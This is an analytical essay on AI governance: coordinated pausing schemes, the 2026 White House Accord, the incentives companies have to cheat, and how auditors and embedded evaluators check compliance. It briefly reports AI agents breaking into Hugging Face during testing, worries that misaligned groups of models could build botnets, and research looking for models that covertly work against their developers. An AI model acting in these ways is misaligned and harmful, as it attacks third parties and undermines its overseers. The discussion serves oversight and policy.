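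The NSA's double role adds to the distrust, because its codebreakers might already have known about weaknesses that have always existed. Whitehouse's remark that the discovery is new is some evidence against this, though the NSA briefed his agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". Industry figures and independent experts also argue that controls on research would harm national security, as Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*. The companies similarly say in their statement that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this work, so stopping them wouldn't stop others from making the same discoveries.

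On balance, the companies and the government were right to withhold the method, but they had much weaker reasons to withhold everything else. They could have said which family of algorithms to replace first and roughly how far the attack was from being practical. Soghoian suggests briefing outside cryptographers, letting them speak publicly, and having NIST rather than the NSA speak for the government. If the threat is serious but years away, hearing that from a few respected experts who had seen the findings would probably have calmed people more than a second official notice did.

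### A remedy that already existed

The companies could report the weaknesses and point everyone to a solution within the same week. Researchers had spent years preparing post-quantum standards to protect against quantum computers, and those standards happened to avoid the new weaknesses too. An organisation that switches to them protects its future messages against these attacks, no matter who has the model. The details also won't need to stay secret indefinitely, because they become less dangerous as more systems switch.

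A developer whose model could design a new pathogen would have no such replacement to recommend, and might have to withhold both the finding and the model for years. The cryptography case therefore can't show whether companies would stay silent or remain paused for that long.

The case is also weak evidence about what companies will sacrifice. Neither company has said that it gave up a product or a training run because of the weaknesses, and reporting them to the government was probably a small sacrifice compared with delaying a major model.

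Even here, the remedy is incomplete. New encryption can't protect messages that someone has already recorded, and owners will have to replace some old devices. Replacing the encryption also leaves the models unchanged, and they may be able to find other weaknesses. Anthropic said its published attack lowered its long-term confidence in the mathematics behind two of the new standards, although the attack is far from practical. If a later model found a practical one, defenders would need another replacement, which might not be ready.

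## Choosing who runs the scheme and what makes it binding

When Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses, nobody had settled who could tell AI companies to stop, or what would happen to a company that refused. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to settle this. In each, developers would pause much the same work, but different people would decide when the pause starts and ends.

### Four versions of the scheme

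Under voluntary pausing, developers make no commitments, but people expect them to publish the results of dangerous capability evaluations before they release a frontier model. This gives outside researchers a "public commentary period" to look for problems. If the researchers find something alarming, they press the developer and its rivals to pause, and each company decides whether to stop and for how long. If a company skips its tests, the public will probably find out only from a whistleblower.

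A pausing agreement is a contract in which developers agree to have a third party test their models, to warn one another when a model fails, and to stop related work until the safety threshold is met. A company that breaks the contract pays a penalty. Developers could instead sign separate contracts with a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which could make pausing a condition of membership.

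A mutual auditor is an outside evaluator that tests several developers' models and can trigger a pause by all of them. Each developer lets the auditor warn the others, pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any company, and resumes only with the auditor's permission. Several auditors could share the work, as long as a failure found by any of them paused every developer.

The last version is a law that would require developers to hire an outside auditor, pause when a model fails and tell a regulator immediately. The regulator would alert the other developers and supervise the investigation.

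| Version | Who tests | Who notifies other developers | Who enforces | Who lifts the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside evaluators or both | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The discovering developer | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
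| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | The regulator | The regulator, through investigations and fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

The auditor's power to enforce is weaker than it looks in the table. An auditor may be able to see that a training run is still going, but it can't fine anyone and has to rely on its contract. Alaga and Schuett point out that in many countries it is very hard to force a company to do what it promised, so a developer can keep training and pay the penalty. If a pause would cost a developer $3 billion and the penalty is $500 million, it saves $2.5 billion by continuing, though it does some damage to its reputation. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying the penalty to revenue. At 10%, a company with $40 billion in annual revenue would owe $4 billion, which is more than the pause would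 cost.

### Why Alaga and Schuett want an auditor first

Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions to voluntary pausing. They expect money, prestige and national interest to outweigh public pressure when the stakes are high. A developer that tests its own models may also unintentionally test them in a way that keeps them just under the danger threshold.

Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign a binding contract with one another, and note that competition law might forbid it. With a mutual auditor, each developer signs a contract only with the auditor. The auditor has less reason than the developer to want a model to pass its evaluations, and its access lets it check, at least partly, whether a developer has stopped. Alaga and Schuett think this version is close to the "sweet spot" between what would be good for society and what companies might accept.

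Alaga and Schuett still want a law eventually. A regulator can compel a company that would rather pay a penalty than comply, and it is the only enforcer in the table that answers to voters. They think a democratic government has to be involved in the decision if a model seriously threatens the public. But they don't want to wait for a law, because passing one takes time and many experts feared that dangerous models would arrive sooner.

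Three years later, their doubts look more justified than their hopes. They recommended that the Frontier Model Forum require its members to commit to pausing, but the published terms of its 2025 agreement don't mention such a commitment. The laws in California, New York and the European Union also don't require a developer to stop because a rival's model failed an evaluation.

Public pressure has done a little more than they expected. They thought a single incident might cause enough outcry to move companies, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been that incident. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No law or contract obliged OpenAI to do this. But public pressure depends on people having something to react to, and when a model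 fails a biology test in private, there is no victim to notice, as there was in OpenAI's break-in.

The mutual auditor already exists in part, since rival developers are evidently willing to let in the same outside evaluators. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett could name only one organisation able to do the job, METR, which then had a different name. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and helped to investigate OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and Irregular has run cyber evaluations for at least three developers.

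The companies have given those outsiders much less authority. Anthropic could veto METR's review in October 2026, which left METR with far less power than an auditor that can stop its client's training runs, let alone a competitor's. So far, the companies have accepted the part of the proposal that demands little of them. Irregular's misconfigured test environment also supports the 2023 paper's concern that auditors would have weaker security than the leading labs and add another point of failure.

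If each developer picks its own auditor, it can pick a lenient one. Suppose one auditor fails any model that solves at least 60 of 100 dangerous tasks, and another fails only those that solve at least 75. A developer whose model solves 70 has a reason to hire the second. Alaga and Schuett also expect that developers who have fallen behind might want their auditor to trigger a pause so that they can catch up. Both problems shrink if the auditors agree on one threshold before anyone knows the scores.

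### What companies and their staff proposed in 2026

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, wrote in an essay quoted by Lawfare that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It is remarkable for a leading company to say this about its most profitable products, and it partly answers the complaint that Anthropic's revised safety policy had dropped its promise to stop.

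It is still a forecast of the company's own behaviour, not a promise. The condition also creates a deadlock. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each promise to pause once the other two have paused, all three can keep their promises without ever pausing. To break the deadlock, somebody has to name a date or event on which they all stop at once, and somebody has to confirm that they did. A failed evaluation could serve as the event and a mutual auditor could confirm the pause, but the offer, as quoted, includes neither.

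The employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the US government to support work on the tools for pacing, which the signatories say the world lacks. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The statement's signatories matter more than its wording. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who are well placed to build some of these tools. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote when he signed that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. He also thought the statement was useful for creating common knowledge, and he is probably right, because an executive who privately wants to slow down now knows that senior people at rival companies have said something similar in public.

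On 4 September the legislators chiefly responsible for three state AI safety laws also urged the labs to pace development together, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They described their laws as the strongest in the country so far, but called coordinated initiatives "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". This is a significant admission from legislators who had just passed laws on the subject, because they were asking the companies to do voluntarily what those laws don't require.

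That month, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier company would give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei called on governments to make other companies match it. He wrote that the second step would need government help because some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging".

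He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of models might do if it were more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

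Amodei also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything, so researchers would have had little to study. This is a fair objection to a pause that starts on a fixed date, but it is much weaker against coordinated pausing, which starts only when a model has shown something worth studying. His 2026 proposal still didn't use such a trigger. He wanted companies to take adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, and he said explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

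The other companies' leaders were encouraging but vague. Altman had already said on a podcast in July that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities. Neither that remark nor the lab heads' September endorsement of a slower pace specified a result that would make a company stop.

Amodei's November essay, the sequel, moved from company promises to law. He outlined five principles for federal legislation:

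- requirements to assess risk
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people
- pacing the frontier

Amodei calls this an early outline, and he describes Anthropic's recent delays as first steps towards following it voluntarily.

His theory is that such steps spread through recruitment. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. There is some support for this, since five other companies promised to hire outside auditors within weeks of Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. But they made that promise at the White House after several break-ins by AI models, so it is hard to know how much the recruits influenced it. A practice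 that attracts researchers is also much easier to copy than one that stops them working.

| Proposal or commitment in 2026 | Trigger | Duty to stop | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute's essay, June | Other frontier developers verifiably slow or pause | None. It describes what Anthropic expects it would do. | None |
| Employees' statement, July | None | None | None. It asks the US government to support work on tools. |
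| Amodei's essay, September | None tied to a failed evaluation | None yet. Limits on the rate of progress would come from later coordination. | Embedded evaluators verify and report. Compulsion would need governments. |
| White House Accord, September | Problems that internal controls or auditors identify | To fix the problem, but not to stop work | A committee of each company's own board |
| Amodei's principles, November | Tests and speed limits, if enacted | To keep within the speed limits, if enacted | The government, if Congress passes a law |

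Everything in the table that is already in effect belongs to the voluntary version on Alaga and Schuett's scale, with some mechanisms from the auditor version.

### The White House Accord

The accord of 29 September deserves a closer look because it is the only one of these documents that several rivals signed as companies. It is two pages long, and President Trump posted it on Truth Social, his social network. As Mascellino describes it, each company is to set up four layers of control over its frontier models:

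1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure its models don't break into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

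This is a sensible way to run a company that makes something dangerous. Covering training as well as deployment is a strength, since the summer's break-ins all involved models under test. But suppose an auditor finds that a model can take down a power grid. Under the accord, the auditor tells the board committee, and the committee makes sure somebody deals with the problem. The company may keep training the model in the meantime. The published terms don't require the auditor to warn the other five signatories, who would have no duty to respond if it did.

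Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Amodei, who signed the accord, sounded less sure at the same event and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, have not signed it.

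The accord set no dates. The deadlines came in December, after the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump had created to oversee the work. Each company is to hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee by the end of January. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired on 31 December could take a year to report, and by then the company would probably have released several newer models.

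Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) helps lead it. This gives the task force more potential for enforcement than the accord has. Alaga and Schuett (2023) suggested that regulators might enforce a pause with their existing powers, and gave the example of the FTC, which was then investigating OpenAI over consumer protection. So far, the task force has spoken more firmly than it has acted. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord creates no legal penalty for such a failure.

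The task force could also hand part of the job back to the industry. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already work under one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine or expel its members. It works because the law requires most brokers to join and a federal agency must approve its rules. Without those two features, an AI company could leave if it disliked a ruling.

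Outside analysts have mostly asked for something similar. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary self-regulation needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, is somewhat more hopeful in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He thinks self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust will also require collaboration with the government and others.

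### Congress after the November elections

The accord includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." As of early December 2026, however, no federal statute required developers to run dangerous capability evaluations or authorized an agency to halt a release because a model had failed one.

There are many proposals. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) discusses the blueprint alongside the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

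Amodei went further that month, calling for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his essay, he explained that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had until then mostly backed policies that kept options open, partly because AI's more radical effects had not yet appeared and were hard to design rules for. His June proposal has a trigger, a duty and an enforcer, and none of the documents in the table above has all three already in effect.

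The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes fairly close to giving the government the power to halt the release of a dangerous model. The Department of Energy would test advanced models, and developers that refused to take part could not release theirs. But the bill would not automatically stop the release of a model that did badly on the test.

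Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that the old Congress hasn't passed will lapse then, so supporters will have to reintroduce them. They will also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules. The accord may make a law harder to pass, because opponents can now say that the companies have already agreed to audits, or it may help, because the companies would struggle to argue that a legal duty to do what they have already promised is too burdensome.

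In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress should act decisively on AI and not leave it to the states, because it is central to national security and foreign relations. This seems right for a pausing scheme. California can fine a developer that does business there, but it can't run classified tests or answer a hotline call from the Chinese government.

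A federal law written around releases would still not cover harm during testing and internal use, such as the summer's break-ins. To create the duty that Alaga and Schuett describe, Congress would have to let a regulator stop training as well as release, and let it extend the order to similar models at companies whose own tests had found nothing. Support for extending orders to other companies would be much harder to win, because it would in effect punish a company for another company's result.

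### Objections about power and self-interest

Many people object to companies governing themselves at all. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, observes that AI providers increasingly set the standards that others use to judge their systems. The danger thresholds in the companies' own safety frameworks are an example.

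Defenders of voluntary schemes can reply that companies know the technology best, that they can change a policy in a week, and that later laws draw on their policies. The laws in California, New York and Europe support the last point. But nothing guarantees that such laws will follow. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that treating voluntary commitments as permanent could produce a decade of them with "no enforceable accountability". On this view, the problem with the accord is the phrase "over time", which sets no deadline. The accord would be much easier to defend if it expired after a year unless Congress had replaced it by then.

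A different complaint is that the leading companies would profit from a slowdown. If having the best model is worth $1 billion a month and a rival is about to overtake the leader, a three-month pause on new models is worth about $3 billion to the leader. Alaga and Schuett accept that a leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause for this reason. They would counter this with transparent evaluations and whistleblower protection, since many employees would have to know about the deception. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the company. He also writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which critics could cite to support their accusation.

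The complaint is stronger against what companies did in 2026 than against the original proposal. The original scheme would also restrict similar models already on the market, so the leader would lose sales too. The pauses of August 2026 left existing products on sale, which favors whichever company sells the most of them. Asking a company whether it would restrict its own best-selling product may be the simplest way to find out if it wants a pause for safety or for profit.

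Letting a regulator decide carries other risks. Alaga and Schuett expect developers to lobby for weak rules, and they worry that a government may want its regulator to go easy on the industry. Terms such as "frontier AI model" are also hard to define in a law that has to last for years. One answer is what they call a regulatory market, in which the government sets the goals and developers must hire an approved private auditor, who chooses the tests and can order a pause. Auditors could change the tests quickly, and the government would not need to employ the best evaluators in the world.

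The auditor would still depend on fees from the companies it might have to stop, and a lenient auditor would attract more clients. The accord has the same flaw because each company hires its own auditor. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Companies may resist this because it would give them less control over who examines them.

The most politically influential objection is that a slowdown would help China, a view held by President Trump and many others. Amodei shares some of this concern, so he opposes stopping AI development altogether and proposes coordinating first among companies in democratic countries. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that the pauses they had in mind would be too short for Chinese companies to catch up meaningfully. Whoever is right, the objection affects who should run the scheme. A legal duty to pause depends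 on an executive branch willing to enforce it, and the current president thinks pausing helps a rival power. A contract with a mutual auditor would not need his approval, which is a practical reason to start there, although officials in his administration decide whether the federal government challenges such a contract under competition law.

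## Why developers might break the agreement, and how compliance is checked

A company still has reasons to cheat under a contract with a shared auditor. If it keeps training while its rivals pause, it can end up with a better model, and if nobody checks, it also keeps its good reputation.

### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B have agreed to pause. If one continues while the other pauses, it gains 10 units of profit and the other loses 10. If both continue, the gains and losses cancel. Each company that continues also adds a 5% risk of a disaster that would cost each company 100, so it imposes an expected loss of 5 on each.

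| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 0, B 0 | A −15, B 5 |
| A continues | A 5, B −15 | A −10, B −10 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by continuing (10 − 5) and 0 by pausing. If B continues, A gets −10 by continuing and −15 by pausing. A therefore does better by 5 if it continues, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and end up with −10, although both would have preferred to pause together.

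Now suppose each company would lose 300 in a disaster. Each company that continues imposes an expected loss of 15 on both, so a company that continues alone gets −5 and its rival gets −25. If both continue, each gets −30. Each company now prefers to pause whatever the other does, so they hardly need a contract. This is true whenever the loss from a disaster is above 200, the point where the expected loss equals the competitive gain of 10. A higher probability of disaster has the same effect. At the original loss of 100, a company will pause if it thinks its own work adds more than a 10% risk of disaster.

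Two equally greedy companies can therefore behave differently because they disagree about the risk. If A estimates the harm at 300 and B estimates it at 100, A pauses, B continues, and A expects to lose 25. Convincing B that the danger is greater would help as much as making B less greedy, and a confirmed evaluation gives both companies the same evidence. They may still disagree, since a company that profits from a low estimate of the risk has an incentive to reach one.

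The example also leaves out most of the harm, because it counts only the companies' own losses. If everyone else would lose 10,000 in the disaster, a company that continues imposes an expected loss of 500 on the public to take 10 from its rival. This is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the penalty.

Suppose an auditor catches a violation with probability d, and the violator pays a penalty F. At the original cost, continuing is worth 5 more than pausing, so the expected penalty, d × F, has to exceed 5 to make pausing the better choice. If the auditor catches half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 10. If it catches one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 50, which companies are much less likely to accept in a contract. In the earlier example, where a pause would cost a developer $3 billion and the penalty is $4 billion, the penalty is large enough only if the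 developer thinks its chance of getting caught is above 75%.

Auditors also sometimes accuse companies that have kept their promise. If this happens with probability f, honest companies sometimes pay the penalty too, and cheating is unprofitable only when (d − f) × F exceeds 5. With a 60% chance of catching a cheat and a 10% chance of accusing an honest company, the penalty has to exceed 10. An auditor that accuses every company doesn't deter cheating, because honest companies face the same penalty.

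### What research on AI races adds

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety even when all of them would prefer a more careful industry. It identifies five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust that others will cooperate, a better result when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss from cooperating when others defect, a smaller gain from defecting when others cooperate, and a worse result when everyone defects.

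In the example so far, A's trust in B makes no difference, because A gets 5 more by continuing than by pausing, whatever B does. Trust matters if pausing together has its own benefit. Suppose each company gets 7 if both pause, perhaps because customers and regulators trust them more. A now prefers to pause if B pauses (7 against 5), but still prefers to continue if B continues (−10 against −15). A should pause only if it thinks B is more than about 71% likely to pause.

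Anthropic's June statement that it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same fits this second version of the game. Here, checking compliance is useful even without a penalty, because a company that wants to pause but fears being the only one needs to see that its rival has stopped.

However, more information doesn't always help. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can each give up some safety to go faster. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and with how much they know about one another's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is just ahead has a strong reason to cut corners. A notice about a dangerous capability can reveal that a rival is ahead, which is an argument for sending it through a third party that removes the sender's name and details of its progress. Evidence that a rival has stopped doesn't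 carry the same risk, so a scheme should have developers share as much of it as they can.

These models simplify a lot. Real companies face the choice repeatedly, and one that cheats this year may find that nobody will pause with it next year. That threat is weaker if the company believes the winner of the current race will stay ahead for good. Some people in the industry seem to believe something like this, now that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

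### Pauses that a company triggers for its own benefit

A company can also abuse a pausing scheme while following its rules. A leading company about to be overtaken can report a failed evaluation and stay ahead for as long as the others must pause. In the earlier example of a three-month pause, staying ahead was worth $3 billion. The company may not have to lie, because a developer with a strong model can usually find a worrying result if it looks hard enough, and it can choose when to look.

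The two-stage trigger makes this a bad bet. The leader must hold back its own model while an independent evaluator runs a second test. If that test wrongly fails 5% of safe models, the false alarm is worth $150 million on average (5% of $3 billion), minus what the leader loses by delaying its next model for about a month. The bet improves if the model is close to the danger threshold, since it might fail the second test half the time. But a leader with such a model may well sincerely believe that everyone should stop.

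A follower gains from a pause when its own models are too weak for the pause to cover them. If it is four months behind and keeps training while the leaders pause for three months, it will be only one month behind when they resume. Alaga and Schuett worried about this mainly where different developers use different auditors. Because the follower's own model will often be too weak to genuinely fail an evaluation, the follower has more to gain from supporting a doubtful alarm about another developer's model, or from objecting when the leaders ask to resume.

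If every developer has to run the same evaluation, a developer that is behind must also pause once its model fails. It can catch up with the leaders but can't overtake them while the pause lasts. The leaders can still lose their lead, and they are the companies the scheme relies on to report bad results.

After each pause, the auditor could publish who triggered it, what the second test found and which companies had releases planned. One false alarm would not prove bad faith, because honest testing also produces them. But a company whose alarms always came just before a rival's release, and were never confirmed by a second test, would need to explain the pattern.

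Hidden results are probably a bigger problem than false alarms. A company can hide a bad result just by keeping its own staff quiet, but it would have to fool an outside evaluator and several suspicious competitors for a false alarm to succeed.

### What an auditor has to check

Alaga and Schuett suggest giving a third party the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings so that it can check four things.

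| What the company promised | Evidence to look for | How the company might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| To stop training | Records of computing jobs, and newly saved copies of the model | Split a run into small jobs, or label it as safety work |
| To limit internal use | Logs of who ran the model and what for | Run a copy outside the logging system |
| To hold back release | Products on sale, and contracts with customers | Put the model inside another product, or give a few customers private access |
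| To deploy the model that evaluators tested | Matching weights, safeguards and surrounding software | Change the model after the test |

Release is the easiest of these to check, because outsiders can buy access to the product and notice when it changes. Internal use is probably the hardest, because the company both runs the model and keeps the logs. The company may not even know how its model is being used, as happened when Anthropic went eleven months without weapons filters or logging on its contractors' platforms.

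**Matching the weights.** An evaluator can record a fingerprint of the model it tests. This is a short code that a standard program calculates from all the weights, and it almost certainly changes if even one weight changes. The evaluator later recalculates the code on the company's servers and compares the two codes to see whether the weights match.

The evaluator can check a random sample of servers instead of every one. If a company serves a different model on 10% of its servers, an evaluator that picks 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one with the different model. The evaluator has to pick the servers and run the program itself, because a dishonest company could send back the code it knows the evaluator expects.

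Fingerprints also change for innocent reasons, such as when a company compresses a model to make it cheaper to run or fixes a small fault after testing. When a fingerprint changes, the evaluator can give both versions of the model the same questions and compare the probabilities each version assigns to every possible next word. Small differences suggest compression, while large ones are a reason to test again.

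Even a perfect match covers only the weights, not the harness, which is the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A company could therefore deploy exactly the weights that passed the test and still give its customers a more dangerous system than the one tested.

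**Records of computing use.** Training a frontier model takes so many chips that it is hard to hide. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁷ calculations and each chip manages 10¹⁵ a second in practice. The run takes about 11.6 million chip-days, so a company using a million chips would finish in 12 days. If the company could hide only 5% of those chips from an auditor, a secret run would take 231 days, longer than most pauses would last. An auditor can therefore miss several per cent of a company's chips and still be fairly confident that the company isn't secretly training a new frontier model from scratch.

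The auditor can be much less confident about smaller runs. A run that needs a hundredth as much computing would take the hidden chips just over two days, and further training of an existing model can be enough to add a dangerous skill. Reinforcement learning is even harder to detect, because much of the work is having the model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. The auditor therefore needs to see what the jobs are for as well as how many chips they use. It also needs to compare the company's records with its electricity use and, where the company rents chips, with the cloud provider's bills.

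Employees can act as whistleblowers by reporting violations that company records leave out. Alaga and Schuett suggest that they could report to an ethics board, an internal audit team or a regulator. A channel to someone outside the company seems essential, because the board may have approved the violation.

The chance that someone reports a forbidden training run depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each employee who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is then 87% if 200 people know, but only 18% if 20 do. In the two-company example, the penalty would have to exceed about 6 for the large team and 27 for the small one. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so the real chance for a large team may be lower.

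Compliance checks should not rely too heavily on whistleblowers in future, because fewer employees may be in a position to report dangers. AI now does a growing share of the leading labs' research, and a training run that once needed 200 people may soon need 20. California's law protects employees who report substantial dangers, but it doesn't help if no employee is able to report them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

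Somebody has to read the logs and ask why a computing job has an odd name, which is easier to do from inside the company. In his September plan for pacing AI progress, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. He wants these outside assessors to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.

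Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for this. A test of the finished model comes too late to catch something like the Hugging Face break-in. It also misses much of what determines the danger, such as whether the company's monitors watch every use of the model and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access by 15 October. The most detailed account of the terms is 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague who works on alignment.

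The team doesn't see customer data or legally privileged material. It normally doesn't see the models' architecture either, because evaluators also work with other companies and Anthropic thinks a leak would do a lot of harm. Anthropic also thinks the architecture rarely matters for assessing risk, but when it does, staff can share it with explicit approval.

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. In November the company announced pilots with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR is examining misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying the models' inner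 workings to help monitor and debug training.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic has no veto. METR may state what access it really got. | Anthropic can require it within categories set in advance, and decides what falls into them. |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports. Apollo can't use what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. |
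| OpenAI and METR | Saved copies of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Independent, though OpenAI can ask for a delay | Confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. |
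| OpenAI and Goodfire | What Goodfire needs to analyse the models' inner workings | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. | Confidential information |

OpenAI's version is narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary and the assessors are credible, but he thinks OpenAI is backing away from the pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, which calls for less than Altman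 had promised.

OpenAI's agreements do have some good features. Transluce can ask for more access as it works. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted report. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can say so publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this openness about the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the pilot.

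For a pausing scheme, the most serious restriction is the one on models that OpenAI uses only internally, because a developer that pauses after a failed evaluation is usually dealing with such a model. If Transluce found that OpenAI was still using the model during a pause, Transluce could tell the board's committee but not the public, and the published terms don't mention a right to tell other developers. The rule about employees' statements would also slow down a report that relied on a whistleblower, since OpenAI would have to confirm the accusation or Transluce's colleagues at Apollo would have to find other evidence.

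Anthropic's written terms are better, but they still allow it to redact a lot. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company could redact any non-public information, a broader scope than the categories it had announced in October. METR shared its main conclusions freely and could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. The older terms of METR's October risk-report review also included a veto.

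Redaction probably matters less for checking a pause than for assessing risk. Confirming that a company has stopped training a model reveals no trade secrets, and a short yes or no from an evaluator with good access would be enough for most rivals. Rivals have more reason to want the evidence when an evaluator says that a model is safe to release. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the focus on verification and auditing is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can check whether a company followed a rule even if nobody yet knows how to check whether the rule is strict enough.

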